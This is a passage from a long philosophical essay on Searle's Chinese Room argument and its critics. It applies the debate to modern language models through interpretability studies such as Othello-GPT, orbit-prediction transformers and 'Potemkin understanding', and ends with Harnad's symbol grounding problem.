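2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
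3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. As with Block's lookup machine, it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the room. The argument would not prove that computers cannot understand Chinese, because a computer might understand it for some reason other than the program it runs, such as what it is made of or what it is connected to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt concede that Searle refutes "logical" strong AI, the thesis that a program which passes the Turing test must understand. But they defend an "empirical" version, the weaker thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria of understanding.

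Most critics accept that the man understands no Chinese but argue that the whole system, or a separate mind created by the running program, might understand it. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would still not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

### The broad argument

Searle's second argument does not mention Chinese at all. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, states it as three axioms and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

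1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

The first axiom means that a program's rules pick out symbols by their form, as in "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1". The second means that thoughts are about things. When someone thinks about an election, the words that go through her head are about the election because of the meanings she attaches to them. Searle thinks the Chinese room demonstrates the third axiom.

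This argument would prove much more than the narrow one. It covers every kind of thought, including arithmetic and perception, and it implies that human minds cannot be programs either.

Searle also defends the third axiom with a variation on the room. The man gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves. A woman looking in through the window decides they are stock market predictions. The rules are the same in every case, so Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

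### Original, derived and "as if" intentionality

Searle's conclusion depends on where intentionality, or aboutness, comes from. A customer's desire for a hamburger is about hamburgers however anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is original. The word "hamburger" on the menu is about hamburgers only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. People also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, which Searle regards as a metaphor that comes naturally because tools extend our purposes. Philosophers call the door's intentionality "as if", meaning it has none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* applies the same label to the apparent understanding that weak AI describes in computers.

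On this scheme, saying that a chatbot knows the capital of Australia is only "as if" talk, even if it helps predict what the chatbot will print. Dennett rejects the scheme because he thinks people's intentionality is derived too. Another objection is that a physical object can apparently be about something without depending on how people interpret it. A photograph of Turing, for example, is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it takes him for someone else. But a photograph doesn't take anything to be true, so the example doesn't show that this kind of aboutness is enough for understanding.

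### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they object to his third axiom. They think it already contains 90 per cent of the conclusion, so it assumes what Searle needs to prove. Researchers who believe in strong AI think that the right processing of symbols, connected to the right inputs and outputs, produces meaning. Searle can't refute them by assuming that it doesn't.

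To show how such an axiom can mislead, they construct a parallel argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. A critic could support this by having a man wave a magnet in a dark room, which stays dark. Yet Maxwell was right, and the moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it oscillates too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for the waves to be visible.

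Searle replies that the analogy fails if the Churchlands mean symbols in the abstract, because physics explains light by what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols cause nothing except the next step of the program. If the Churchlands mean the physical machine that runs the program, it may well have other effects, such as heat and hum, but according to strong AI the machine's physical features don't matter.

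Defenders of strong AI can hold that a program has to run to produce understanding, but that it doesn't matter what material it runs on. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this view with a parody of Searle's argument, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody goes wrong because following a recipe is a physical process, and so is running a program. Searle could answer that following the same recipe with sand makes no cake, so the ingredients matter as well as the steps. The two sides therefore disagree about whether understanding depends on the material that runs the program or only on how the program's steps cause one another.

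The luminous room analogy shows that failing to see meaning in a room full of symbols is poor evidence that there is none, but it gives no positive reason to think there is any. Maxwell had a reason to think light was electromagnetic, because his equations predicted electromagnetic waves that travel at the speed of light. Nobody has derived meaning from symbol processing in a comparable way.

### Causal powers and the simulated brain

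Searle argues that brains cause minds. For example, he says that at least one kind of thirst results when a substance called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He concludes that anything else with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car equally fast. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and for all anyone knows, so might something made of silicon chips. But the chips would need the right causal powers, and Searle denies that a program could supply them.

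Searle argues that a program can only simulate what a brain does, and that a simulation is not the real thing. A simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and a simulated stomach does not digest pizza. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a mathematician writing out a proof produces a proof. Searle would reply that even this is a proof only for the people who read it. The two sides disagree partly about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like a proof.

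Searle never identifies which of the brain's powers matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot, which an artificial mind would not need. They cite electronic versions of the retina and of the cochlea, the hearing organ in the inner ear, that the engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues built without any of the brain's chemicals. The devices' output was very similar to that of the natural organs. This is evidence about the early stages of sight and hearing, and at most indirect evidence about meaning.

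Supporters of the brain simulator reply propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the hamburger story. They argue that if the speaker understands the story, so does the machine. In response, Searle imagines the man in the room operating a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (junction between neurons) in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which taps to turn, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the order of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

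The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer relies on a different kind of evidence from the original room, where Searle could report that he understood nothing. Nobody can report on behalf of the pipes, so he has to rely on the feeling that waterworks don't understand. Searle adds that the man could go through all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, but he would again only be carrying out a process.

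A gradual version is harder to answer. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before. If the chips lack the brain's special powers, Searle has to hold that at some stage she stops meaning anything by her words, although her friends notice no change and she reports none. This is strange but not contradictory, and the case can't prove that the chips preserve meaning.

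### Other minds and unreliable intuitions

The other minds reply extends Turing's polite convention to any computer that behaves as a Chinese speaker would. Searle answers that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others. If the room can produce the behaviour without understanding Chinese, then the behaviour is not the same thing as understanding.

Turing could agree with that, since he claimed only that conversation is good evidence. Searle goes further. He grants that it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, though he thinks we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But neuroscientists may one day explain all of a person's behaviour by the firing of neurons, and nobody would then conclude that the person had no mind. To treat the robot differently, Searle needs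 his claim that brains cause minds and programs do not, so his answer to the other minds reply is only as strong as the broad argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other critics who think Searle relies on an intuition he should not trust. Block replied in 1980 that Searle's argument depends on the intuition that certain things do not think, and that science can overturn such intuitions. The psychologist Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens cannot believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. He also suspects that the slowness of the room misleads us, as the slowness of the magnet does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that speed matters, because if we met creatures that thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

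Searle denies that his argument has anything to do with common sense, because he takes the distinction between symbols and meanings to be a matter of logic. But some of his examples depend on intuition more than others. Larry Hauser objects that the man in the room may understand Chinese without being aware of it. We can test this by showing the man the Chinese word for "hamburger" and asking him in English to pick out what it names from a tray of food. He could only guess, which gives us a reason, independent of how things seem to him, to deny that he understands the word as Chinese speakers do. No similar test shows that the water pipes, or the room as a whole, understand nothing.

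### Does syntax depend on an observer?

The first axiom of Searle's original argument assumed that computers really do manipulate symbols. He later decided that this conceded too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that computers manipulate symbols only relative to someone who interprets them that way. Physics describes voltages and masses, but not 0s and 1s. Engineers may treat 4 volts as one digit and 7 volts as the other, and they could equally well use cogs, water or trained pigeons. On the textbook definition of computation, he claims, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. He concludes that nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way that biologists discovered that leaves carry out photosynthesis.

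In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) replies that a physical system runs a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. A computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key. A pattern that someone picks out of a wall afterwards does not depend in this way on what might have happened. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a limited form of Searle's claim. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the same series of states as a given program would with a given input. Chalmers's standard requires more than such a series, and it excludes the wall.

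Searle had conceded that a stricter definition might do this, but he still held that someone has to assign the computational roles. People do choose which voltage to call 1, but whether a circuit would have switched at a different voltage is a fact about the circuit that doesn't depend on the label.

Searle's later claim also creates a problem for his earlier argument. If a computer's activity counts as symbol manipulation only because its users interpret it that way, then the computer in itself is a physical system of causes and effects. An axiom about syntax does not settle whether those causes and effects could give rise to meaning.

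### A rulebook of printed weights

A language model contains no script about restaurants, so the man in the room would need new instructions. Suppose the people outside give him the model's printed weights and a table with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. When a Chinese question arrives, he finds each token in the table by its shape and copies the numbers beside it. He multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products and does the arithmetic for attention, layer after layer, until he has a score for every token in the vocabulary. He writes down the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

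For Llama 3.1 405B, the book of weights would fill 405 million pages at a thousand weights a page. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. If the man in the room did one multiplication every ten seconds without a break, a single token would take him about 128,000 years, and the arithmetic would not teach him what the Chinese words mean.

Searle and the Churchlands argued about a similar case in 1990. The Churchlands thought that neural networks escape Searle's argument because their basic operation is to transform lists of numbers, not to follow rules for symbols. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one part of a network. None of them speaks Chinese. He also said that one man working step by step can compute anything that a network computes in parallel. The Churchlands objected that a gym on the scale of a brain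 would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of ten thousand Earths. They also pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. The second objection is serious, but it concerns whether a whole can understand what its parts do not, and it applies equally to the original room. The printed weights support Searle's claim that using numbers does not get around the argument, because the man understands the numerals as numbers but doesn't need to know what any of them has to do with food.

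Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room is persuasive because it relies on an outdated picture of AI, in which a designer writes the rules and the symbols are related only in the ways those rules specify. A trained network differs in both respects. Kim cites a small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic using a method based on the Fourier transform, a way of breaking patterns into waves. Neither the designers nor the training examples had supplied this method. Another network, trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the eight-by-eight board.

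The man could find some of this structure in his book by comparing the rows of numbers. The row for the Chinese word for hamburger would probably resemble the rows for other food words. The rulebook of 1980 would not have shown him that. He would learn that these symbols are related, but not that they stand for food.

Kim also reports that models trained on pictures and models trained on text group things in similar ways, and suggests that the structure of the world best explains this. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that much of the overall similarity disappears after a statistical correction, although concepts that are close together in one model still tend to be close together in another. Kim does not take any of this as proof of understanding, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

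Kim also notes that the man in the old picture cannot tell what kind of material he is processing. Some language models, by contrast, produce reports about their own internal states that depend causally on those states. This distinguishes those models from the rulebook, but the man still cannot tell from his multiplications whether the answer is about hamburgers or Canberra. Asking the chatbot whether it understands does not settle the matter either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT's output in 2024 included a claim to understand English words and an explanation of the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", followed by a statement that Searle's argument applied to it. People have written so much about the Chinese Room that a model could produce either statement by following its training text.

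Learning therefore changes where the rules come from and how the symbols are related, but the narrow argument doesn't depend on either. The man could still, in principle, run the program without understanding anything. The program is still formal in the sense of the first axiom, and the weights normally stay fixed while a chatbot answers, as the rulebook did.

The third axiom is no better proved than before, but the examples that made it attractive are weaker for language models. An observer who wanted to read a model's tokens as chess moves would need a reading that fits billions of learned relations, and probably only a very contrived one would. The model's weights also have the values they do partly because people ate hamburgers and wrote about them. Searle's axiom does not cover this history, because it is about syntax "by itself". But anyone who thinks the history gives a model's words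 their meaning has to explain why it gives the man with the printed weights no idea what a hamburger is.

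## The functionalist view: the running system understands

Functionalists think Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man. They define a mental state by its causal role, as people define a doorstop by what it does, so a rubber wedge and a brick can both be doorstops. On this view, the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a state that typically arises from atlases and geography lessons and leads to the answer "Canberra". It also leads a traveller who wants to see the national parliament to go to Canberra. Neurons play that role in people. If something in the Chinese room plays it, the room has the belief, whatever the man thinks he is doing.

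This definition allows for minds very unlike ours, and critics think it allows for too many. In 1978 Ned Block imagined every citizen of China with a list of phone numbers to call whenever their own phone rang, so that the pattern of calls matched the pattern of firing neurons in someone's brain. He mainly wanted to know whether the nation could be in pain when none of its people were, but we can also ask whether it could understand a sentence. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours and pass binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. A functionalist has to accept that a stadium could understand Portuguese, though it would have to do much more than translate one sentence.

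### The man as a processor

The systems reply, which Searle considered perhaps the most common answer to his argument, holds that the whole system understands. It compares the man to a computer's processor, which carries out the instructions. The system also includes the rulebook, the stored Chinese text and the paper on which he keeps intermediate results. The philosopher Margaret Boden added that, likewise, a person understands English, and the brain makes this possible without understanding English itself.

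The reply, like the Churchlands' answer to the Chinese gym, holds that a whole can understand what its parts do not. The philosopher David Cole illustrated this by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious and knew that it was squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would not believe that together they understood English, even though they did.

Searle tried to remove the other parts of the system by having the man memorise everything. The man could then converse in Chinese outdoors, with the whole system inside him, yet Searle argued that he would understand no more than before.

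Searle's answer assumes that a person understands whatever a system inside him understands. Jack Copeland doubts this, because parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although few cricketers could solve them on paper. Block and Cole argue that the man would contain a second person, who speaks only Chinese. Suppose a waiter warned him in Chinese that his soup was poisoned. Words of alarm would come out of his mouth in Chinese, but he would keep eating. Searle would conclude that nobody had understood the warning, while his critics would conclude only that the English speaker hadn't.

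The soup example should worry functionalists too. A belief that the soup is poisoned normally makes people put down the spoon, but the memorised program does not control the man's hand, so it fills only the part of the belief's role that concerns talking.

### The virtual mind reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands. The virtual mind reply is that the running program may create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the system, as a games console creates characters. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and stupid, so neither character is the console. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

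Cole developed it by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's programs answered questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass a demanding Turing test would also have to answer "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The replies would not give Searle's height, breakfast or politics, and would depend on nothing about him except his diligence. Cole concludes that anyone who understands the questions must have different beliefs and memories from Searle's. If so, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that nobody understands.

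He also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. When questioned in either language, the program replies that it doesn't know the other. If there are minds behind the two sets of answers, there must be two of them, and neither can be the man or the whole system.

Cole's conclusion is conditional, and the argument doesn't establish that the condition holds. Sherlock Holmes also has memories that Arthur Conan Doyle lacked, and nobody infers that Holmes understands English. The comparison is imperfect, because Doyle understood the lines he wrote for Holmes, whereas nobody in the room understands the Chinese answers before they appear. But a language model with a persona can generate fictional answers to Cole's questions, and those answers may describe a consistent character without being anyone's memories.

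Stevan Harnad and the physicist Roger Penrose reject the reply. Harnad dismisses virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics. He asks whether the program itself understands, and he ties understanding to conscious feeling, which he thinks requires sensory connections to the world. Anyone who accepts that link will want evidence that the virtual agent feels something, which good answers in Chinese don't provide. But the link needs a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's 1980 argument does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness, and that someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

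Penrose imagines a room as large as India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany their work without affecting the consciousness of anyone who did it. Cole's thought experiment about conscious neurons answers this well, since the neurons would also be unaware of their owner's understanding of English. Penrose separately argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computation can't explain consciousness.

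The systems and virtual mind replies work against Searle's narrow argument. His second premise is that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, which counts against strong AI only if he is the one who should come to understand it. Defenders of strong AI can claim instead that running the program creates understanding somewhere, and his failure to understand Chinese doesn't refute that. However, neither reply gives a reason to think that this understanding exists. They also don't answer the broad argument, because a virtual mind would need thoughts with meaning, and according to Searle's third axiom, syntax can't provide any.

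### Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

Conceptual role semantics challenges that axiom. It holds that a symbol gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it to other symbols. Someone who understands "Canberra is the capital of Australia" will infer that Canberra is a city and that Sydney is not the capital, and will reconsider the sentence on hearing that the government has moved. If a person repeated the sentence but did none of this, we would doubt that she meant what we mean by "capital". On this theory, symbols that a system connects in the right ways have meaning because of those connections.

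Millière and Buckner report that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in 2022. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning cannot always come from contact with things, since "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither names a clear object. People use their concepts when they write, so their text contains plenty of evidence about how those concepts are related. A model could learn the concepts' roles from the text without encountering what they describe.

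The theory has well-known difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on the whole web, then any new belief could change the meaning of every word, and two people with different beliefs about Canberra may never mean the same thing by its name. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from a web of inferences. A detailed atlas of an imaginary country would support as many inferences as an atlas of Australia, and no one could tell from the inferences alone which country exists. Block's version of the theory avoided part of this problem by including links from the senses and to action, which a text-only model does not straightforwardly have.

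Critics also question whether models make inferences at all. After "Curiosity killed the", a model produces "cat" because the words go together, not because a premise supports a conclusion. Inferring means being guided by what follows from what, a standard one can fail to meet. Millière and Buckner describe some experiments that bear on this. In 2025 researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to trace variables through short programs, where one variable may take its value from another. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts, then developed a general method that did not depend on which variables or values were involved. Other work from 2025 found that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that what they have learned about the world can override it. Similarly, people are more likely to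 accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable.

### Othello-GPT

Anyone who infers from the training objective alone that a model cannot have learned such roles commits the redescription fallacy. A student who works only to pass an exam may still learn chemistry. Avoiding the fallacy does not show that a model has learned anything deep, however. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful form of scepticism, which holds that models succeed by filling in between examples they have memorised and fail when a task is unlike anything in their training.

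Researchers test this view by looking for representations inside the network. Millière and Buckner give two main conditions for a representation. The internal state must carry information about a feature, and the network must use that information. Researchers check the first condition with a probe and the second by altering the state and observing whether the output changes accordingly.

The best-known case comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so legality depends on discs elsewhere on the board whose colours keep changing. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of games. Each transcript listed up to 60 squares in order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then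 used simple probes to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity so that one square appeared to hold the other colour, the network switched to predicting moves that would be legal on the edited board.

A man who worked through Othello-GPT's weights by hand would not know that he was playing a game. Yet the numbers on his paper would encode the board position, and someone with the right probe could read it or change it. The system would therefore contain information about the board that the man lacked, as the systems reply claims, but this would not settle whether the system understood Othello.

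Researchers have found comparable structure in models trained on ordinary text. Kim cites a 2024 study which found that Llama-2 models had formed internal representations of places' geographical coordinates. Altering the relevant neurons changed the models' answers to spatial questions. Another study from that year found that models produce the name of a country's capital partly by adding one vector to another.

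Later work qualified the Othello result. According to Millière and Buckner, the network seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. There is no evidence that it simulates play several moves ahead.

### Does predicting orbits teach physics?

A network can contain a readable map of the board and still not use it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a few examples of a new task and examining how they generalised. For example, a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn the forces on a planet.

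They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each a series of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is a measure of fit that reaches 1 when predictions match exactly). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. To make the task easier, they included two known forces from every system in the test, so that only the distance had to vary.

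The network's predictions were poor. The researchers ran five samples of solar systems through a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were good enough to learn from.

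The same study returned to Othello, with mixed results. The researchers gave each board position a random label, trained networks on a few examples and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same position received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on millions of games scored 0.70, and one without that pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained network was worse at giving different positions different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, as we would expect if it had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. But pretraining helped considerably with more natural questions. It raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when the task was to say which colour had more discs, so the network had evidently learned something useful about the board.

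Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model that could use Newton's law might still have failed to apply it here. The test is also weak evidence about models released since mid-2025.

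In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit model's failure partly to its design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start it had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, the best simple readout of the coordinates from its token vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, too imprecise to work out distances reliably. The researchers gave a new network ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make it more robust.

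The new network learned different things depending on how many past positions it received. When it received only the last two, a probe could read the gravitational force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it received a hundred, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The researchers call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network predicted positions more accurately.

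The evidence comes only from probes, which show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The problem was also simpler than the original, because every sun had the same gravitational pull and the force depended only on position. Still, the study shows that a transformer can form an internal model of the mechanics under suitable conditions, and that accurate prediction does not determine which model it forms.

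Liu and colleagues regard the Keplerian network as a mere curve-fitter. That seems too harsh, since planets do move in near-ellipses. Kepler didn't know Newton's law, yet he understood the statement that Mars moves in an ellipse. A network that lacks the law has missed the explanation of the orbits, but it may still have learned something about them.

### Potemkin understanding

For a functionalist, someone who understands a concept should be able to use it as well as define it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which language models can define a concept but not use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when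 asked, correctly said so.

A few examination questions can expose a person's misunderstanding because the person will repeat the same mistake. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. An interpretation *f* of a concept classifies possible examples and definitions as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set *S* is a keystone if the only interpretation a human might have that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere, so it would pass an examination that any human with a misunderstanding would fail.

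The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed about 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing examples, and about 27 per cent of the time when recognising them (a failure score of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). The best model at producing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed 23 per cent of the time and the worst, Qwen2-VL, 62 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, was no better than average at producing examples and worse than average at editing them.

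Some of these failures are less strange than the label suggests. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one in correct metre. The witness in Turing's sample exchange says he never could write poetry, and we don't conclude that he doesn't know what a sonnet is. So for some of the concepts, a definition may not be a keystone even for humans. Recognising an example takes less skill, so mistakes there are better evidence of confusion. However, the examples of psychological bias came from Reddit posts, and experts had to judge which ones qualified.

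The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones, but the argument about examinations doesn't depend on the exact rates. Turing's oral examination works for pupils because we know how pupils go wrong. An examiner who wants to find out whether a chatbot understands "capital" should not settle for a good definition, but should ask it to apply the word to unfamiliar cases, such as a country whose parliament and government sit in different cities. Functionalists can welcome this advice, because they can hold that a program could understand and still conclude that a particular program doesn't.

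### Do learned models refute the Chinese Room?

To support his claim that the Chinese Room relies on an outdated picture of AI, Kim contrasts the thought experiment with the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one life and five. That dilemma stays the same if a self-driving car replaces the trolley, but he argues that the Chinese Room loses some of its appeal when a trained network replaces the rulebook.

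This is a fair point about the picture, although the studies of orbits and Othello suggest that networks can learn a patchy model of their subject rather than a faithful one. Kim says explicitly that he is not refuting Searle. The findings he cites weaken the intuition behind the broad argument's third axiom, but they do not affect the narrow argument, as the case of the printed weights illustrates.

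Kim also proposes replacing the question "Does it understand?" with three: how well a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has conscious experience. He gives the Chinese Room a high score for experience, because the man is conscious, and scores near zero for the other two. He concludes that the room shows only that experience is not enough for understanding. But the high score for experience depends on counting the man's experience as the system's, which the systems reply rejects. If one of Cole's neurons were conscious, its experience would not be Cole's, and in the same way the man's experience is not the room's.

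The journalist Robert Wright goes further and declares Searle's argument dead in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, because language models place words in a "semantic space". His example is a graph of animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so more similar animals are closer together. A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and Wright argues that a word's position represents its meaning much as brain structures do.

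Wright's readers can interpret the graph because he has labelled its axes. If he relabelled them "price" and "sweetness", the numbers and distances would stay the same. A model's far larger web of relations would fit fewer alternative readings, but Searle could still call it only a more elaborate form of syntax. Wright's answer is his definition of understanding as the use of information-processing structures that work like those critical to understanding in a human brain. This is functionalism, and anyone who accepts it has already rejected Searle's broad argument. To answer Searle's narrow argument, Wright would also need the systems or virtual mind reply.

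Wright concedes that models lack some elements of understanding. He recalls one that identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify her son. Under conceptual role semantics this is a serious gap, since the inference from "mother of" to "child of" is part of what the words mean. He also anticipates the objection that a map of words relates words only to other words, and points to models that process pictures as well as text. A chatbot that can identify the apple in front of a phone's camera has a connection to apples that the man in the Chinese Room lacks.

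## The view that words need a link to the world or to a speaker's intentions

When a chatbot names the apple in front of a phone's camera, its sentence can be true or false only if the word "apple" in it stands for apples. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a case based on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to a friend. His message is about a particular mathematician, Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, so it is neither true nor false. If a chatbot's sentences are like the trail, they aren't true or false either, even if readers find them useful.

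Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. People who doubt that a language model's words refer to things usually argue either that the model has had no contact with those things or that it doesn't intend to say anything about them.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 Harnad turned the worry about contact with the world into what he called the symbol grounding problem. In his example, a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to other strings, so it never reaches anything except characters. The example owes a lot to the Chinese Room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle asked about understanding, whereas Harnad asked how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning of their own.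 Otherwise their meaning would be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as Harnad put it (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Harnad thought the problem could be solved by starting with the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of sensory representation he proposed. An iconic representation is a likeness of what reaches the senses, and lets a system tell how much two inputs differ. A categorical representation keeps only the features that members of a category share, and lets the system recognise a horse as a horse. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine to form others. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description, without having seen a zebra.

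How many words must be learned through the senses is partly a mathematical question, which Harnad and others studied in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). A dictionary can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", the arrows between them form a loop, and a learner who knows neither word can't learn either from the dictionary. A learner who already knows "not" and "big" can work out "small". A dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain loops, because tracing definitions back through a finite list of words eventually leads to a word already seen. The learner therefore has to know at least one word in every loop beforehand. Harnad, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, puts the smallest sufficient set at about 1,000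 words.

His robotic version of the Turing test follows from this. The machine has to interact with the things its words stand for, as well as talk about them, for a lifetime. If someone asks for an apple, it has to find one and hand it over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad also questioned whether a machine could pass even the typed test without sensory and motor abilities. Yet Llama 3.1, which had learned only from text, passed for the human in more than half of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games when it was given a persona. Harnad attributes such successes to cheating, because language models draw on the words of countless people whose own language is grounded.

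The dictionary argument assumes that the relations among words can never reveal what they stand for. Scholars have deciphered some ancient scripts from inscriptions alone, but they already spoke other languages and knew what people tend to write about. A language model starts without those advantages, but its training text contains far more evidence than a dictionary does.

### The octopus on the cable

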